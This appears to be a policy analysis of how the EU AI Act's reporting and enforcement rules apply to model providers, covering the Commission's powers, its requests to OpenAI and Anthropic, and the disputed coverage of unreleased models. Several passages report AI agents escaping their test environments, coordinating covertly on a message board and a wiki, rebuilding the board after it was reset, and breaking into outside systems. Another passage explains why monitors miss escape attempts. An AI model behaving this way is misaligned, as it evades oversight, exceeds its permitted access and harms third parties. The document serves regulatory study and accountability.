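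The deadline is also uncertain because it depends on when OpenAI learned of the incident. If it first learned from the researchers' account of 11 September, a report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due by 16 September, and one on serious harm to property by 26 September. OpenAI would then have missed the first deadline but not the second when the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that there was no formal report. If its staff had known since the summer, it would have missed both.

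OpenAI reported only the more serious of these two incidents. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That interpretation would be consistent with the Act's wording but harder to reconcile with the Guidelines.

### Relying on the provider

The reporting system works only if a provider notices an incident, recognises that its own model was involved and decides that the harm is serious enough to report. Each of these steps was difficult in these cases.

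OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the agents' coordination before the Hugging Face attack. According to Küsters, who draws on a presentation by OpenAI staff, the company discovered the message board after about two months, when unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the vulnerabilities that had made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

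If the Code had required OpenAI to report the first discovery immediately as a near miss, the AI Office might have heard about the problem before the attack on another company. The duty to update a Model Report would not have helped much with the unreleased model, because a company doesn't need to submit the report until it releases the model.

Küsters explains why monitoring can fail even when agents don't hide their actions. Some agents apparently recognised in their written reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate, but a company has to find such passages among millions of runs. Suppose its agents carry out ten million runs a month and 100 of them involve an attempt to escape. A monitor that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs would produce 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would have to check, on average, more than 100 alerts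 to find each real attempt.

Outsiders have found some incidents first. Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on an abandoned German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include searching public forums, which could have revealed the wiki. They also include searching software repositories such as RubyGems. But signatories don't have to use these methods, and the Code's definition of post-market monitoring covers only models already on the market.

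It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to TNW, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in early September that it had, but would not say when the report arrived. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported it. Hennis finds no harm in the case that clearly meets the Act's definition, so a report may have been voluntary.

Companies can be slow to disclose incidents they know about. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian case and announced an internal framework for reporting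 incidents faster.

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make reporting less threatening. But a report can still lead to an investigation, as OpenAI's report on Hugging Face did. Companies will have little reason to report borderline cases if silence seems safer, so the AI Office needs other ways to learn about them. The Code helps a little, because signatories must tell users and downstream providers about any direct channels for reporting incidents. But a victim such as RubyGems may not be a user or downstream provider, and may not know whose model attacked it.

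### Proposed changes

Most proposals would have providers report earlier and on a wider range of events. Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise during testing before release. They could do this through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure. According to MLex, some lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to amend the Act itself to cover technology still in testing. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's negotiator, believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs, but he also wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies.

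Arnold and Llerena make more detailed proposals, mainly for US legislators. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, as well as events that reveal unexpected dangerous abilities or security failures. The requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. They argue that reports are meant to produce information, so the duty to report should not depend on a company first establishing complicated facts. The EU definition is simpler than the American ones they criticise, but the RubyGems case raises the same problem.

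A wider duty would produce many more reports, mostly about minor events. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by accepting a short notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They also want regulators to be able to change the list of reportable events, because some kinds of incident will become familiar and no longer be worth reporting individually.

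Some harms build up from many small actions. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* describes a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocent to Anthropic's Claude. It proposes that the Commission extend its Article 73 guidelines to cumulative incidents like this. Those guidelines concern high-risk systems, but the same gap could affect general-purpose models, since a provider that judges each task separately may never find a serious incident.

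The most useful change would be a duty to notify the AI Office whenever an agent leaves its test environment and enters someone else's system, whether or not it causes harm. A company can establish that this happened much more easily than it can value the damage, and the first notice could be a few lines long. The AI Office could propose the duty when it next reviews the Code, which it must do by mid-2027. That would probably be quicker than amending the Act, but it would bind only the companies that signed the new version. To bind other providers and end the dispute over unreleased models, legislators would have to change the Act's definition of a serious incident and clarify its exemption for testing.

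## How does the EU enforce these duties, and what has it done so far?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties of model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Commission has had all these powers since 2 August 2026, but in the first four months it publicly used only the mildest, the power to ask questions. By 6 December it had announced no formal decisions against providers and had fined none of them.

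### From questions to fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

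If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's parameters and the machines that run it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company stop logging this access, which should prevent the company from learning which tests the Commission runs.

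Independent evaluators rarely get this much access. METR, for example, had to accept Anthropic's redactions, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. Finding suitable testers may be harder than getting access. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know how to test these models have recently worked with the companies that make them.

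Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although a recall is harsher than an order to reduce risk, the article sets no specific condition for it, only the general one that any measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

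Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of its turnover. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaking the rules, for failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for refusing access to a model, or for failing to take a required measure.

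Before it fines a provider, the Commission must open formal proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

| Article | Power | Main condition | Public use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Needed to assess compliance | Yes, from 24 August |
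| 92 | Evaluate a model | Information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | None announced |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Necessary and appropriate; an evaluation must come first if the measure is to reduce systemic risk | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider | Intentional or negligent breach, after preliminary findings | None |

The Commission can use its other powers without first opening proceedings. In urgent cases, these include ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The power to order interim measures could be open to challenge because it comes from the implementing regulation, and Articles 88 to 94 of the Act don't mention it.

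The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts the period. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until 1 October 2031. A request for information on 1 March 2028 would extend this deadline to 1 March 2033. Further requests could not extend it beyond 1 October 2036, unless a court case suspended the period.

### Older models and earlier conduct

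Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply with the Act. Until then, the Commission probably cannot fine them for failing to publish a training summary for such a model.

This extra time could last longer than legislators intended. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 could therefore argue that the new version also has until August 2027. For high-risk AI systems, a significant design change ends the equivalent exemption, but the Act has no such rule for models.

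The Commission may also have difficulty penalising conduct from before August 2026. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties for models already applied then, but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine. EU law doesn't normally allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. OpenAI's agents used RubyGems in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, both before the Commission gained those powers. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that OpenAI had still not corrected.

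### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not amend the core model rules in Articles 51 to 55, which classify models and set out providers' duties, or the enforcement powers in Articles 88 to 94 and 101.

It did slightly change the Code's legal position. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act, which would have given it general validity. Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

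The larger change is that the AI Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built by the same company or group as their underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties until a company complies.

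The Act does not let the Commission carry out inspections or impose daily penalties when it is investigating only a model. Suppose the developer of Tern-2, the imaginary model from earlier sections, refused to hand over information. The AI Office could penalize the company for each day of delay if it were investigating the company's chatbot, but it would have to use the procedure for an ordinary fine if it were investigating only the model. This difference is hard to justify, since the evidence about both is likely to be on the same computers.

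The Omnibus also limits fines for medium-sized companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. But this limit applies only to fines under Article 99, which covers AI systems, so it doesn't help medium-sized model developers.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't treat simple requests separately, and Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to reply.

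Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents to Euractiv that week. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. They covered:

- **Security.** The Commission asked how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **External evaluation.** It wanted to know how much access outside testers get and what the company does with their recommendations.
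- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies follow the use of a model after release.

The companies' published frameworks are especially vague on outside testing, so the AI Office could use the replies to compare companies even if it never opens a case.

The Commission sent the copyright questions to a larger group of more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. It was therefore following up the missing summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues had documented in January.

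Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months. A request therefore doesn't show that the Commission suspects a breach. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission took a firmer tone after more details of the summer's incidents emerged. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

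In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, which matters because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

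Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, which is accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

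Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission would still have to establish what went wrong, which duty the company failed to meet, and whether that duty applied to models in testing.

### Do the duties cover a model before its release?

The Commission holds that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Several lawyers doubt this. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around events such as placing a product on the market. Applying it to an unreleased model therefore raises difficult questions, and he sees no clear consensus on them.

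The Act's provisions on scope support the product reading. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". A company becomes a model's provider by releasing it. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) exempts pre-release research, testing and development. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also make most sense for a product people can already obtain.

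Other parts of the Act support the Commission's view. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only on release day. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities, which can be before training has finished. Recital 114 refers to the model's entire lifecycle, though a recital can't override an article.

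Neither reading easily fits all of these provisions, but a middle reading fits most of them. Suppose Tern's developer leaves Tern-2's parameters on an unprotected server in March 2027 and releases the model in September. The developer broke the Act in March on the Commission's reading, but on the strict product reading the duties did not apply then. On the middle reading, the developer becomes answerable in September for how it handled the risks of development, including those in March. This reading gives the word "development" a meaning and still lets researchers experiment with models they never release.

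However, the middle reading would leave a serious gap, because a company could keep its most capable model for internal use indefinitely and never become answerable for it. The Act's text probably allows this if the company never makes the model or a product based on it available in the EU. The disputed exception for testing in real-world conditions might help the Commission, but only where an agent reaches real systems.

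OpenAI is a better test case for the Commission than a company with no released models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it did, it would not need to prove that the break-in itself was a reportable incident.

Gori points to a related question in EU law on defective products, where a manufacturer may argue in its defence that it never meant to release the product. For AI, he asks whether a company need only show that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Article 101 suggests the second approach, because it allows fines for negligence. The Court of Justice would ultimately decide both issues, but a case could take years to reach it.

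### What could a recall achieve?

A recall is simplest for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can block access for customers in the EU, but companies that have built products on the model would then lose those products. The Commission would have to weigh that damage against the risk from the model.

Recalling a model is much harder once its parameters have been published. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use. If Tern-2's parameters were published, its developer could delete its download page and ask hosting sites to remove copies, but it could not disable the copies on other people's machines or the modified versions made from them.

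Article 93 is also directed at providers, and most people who modify an open model use too little compute to count as providers under the Guidelines, so the Commission would often have no one it could give an order to. For open models, it has to act before release, relying on either the disputed reading of the Act or interim measures.

Restricting sales would not have stopped the summer's incidents either, because the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. A company can keep testing a model in California after withdrawing it from the EU. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that market restriction is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that providers can claim to have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He thinks regulators should specify measures to prevent the next incident, which could include limiting a model's internet access until the company has solved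 its safety problems. The Commission would probably achieve more with binding commitments of this kind than with a recall.

### Staff, experts and complaints

The AI Office has few people for this work. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, with support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. A July report counted 36 people in the unit concerned. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160.

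Reading the documents alone could occupy a unit of 36 people. If providers wrote a Model Report and one update a year for each of 40 models, the unit would have to read 80 long technical documents, as well as check Frameworks, handle incidents and prepare cases against two of the richest AI companies. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but it sets no number and makes the resources subject to the ordinary budget procedure. It also gives the office many more AI systems to supervise.

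The scientific panel makes up for some of this. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio and Maarten Herbosch, who co-wrote one of the analyses of the Hugging Face case. The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself.

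The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, without a new selection procedure. It also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Part-time experts can design tests and judge evidence, but they can't replace permanent staff who follow each company from month to month.

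Outsiders can contribute information through three channels:

- A general complaint tool accepts reports about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
- Downstream providers have their own channel for complaints that a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.
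- Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a whistleblower tool.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that only the whistleblower tool is anonymous. That tool may also be the most useful of the three, because the summer's failures happened inside companies, where customers could not see them. None of the three clearly suits a victim such as RubyGems, because even the general tool concerns AI systems, not models in a laboratory.

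### Pressure from both sides

Supporters of the Act want the Commission to move faster. Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to "act immediately". Calls for action grew in September, when Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading companies together to discuss the idea, although a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

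Others want lighter rules. France and Germany have pushed for a higher compute threshold, and the Omnibus began as an effort to reduce the burden on companies. Any fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would also risk a dispute with the US government. When the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, American officials denounced it as an attack on American companies.

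The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, about four months after the strictest duties began to apply, and issued its first fine almost two years later. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would start at about the same point. If a fine took as long, it would come in late 2028, when the companies would probably have replaced the models involved several times.
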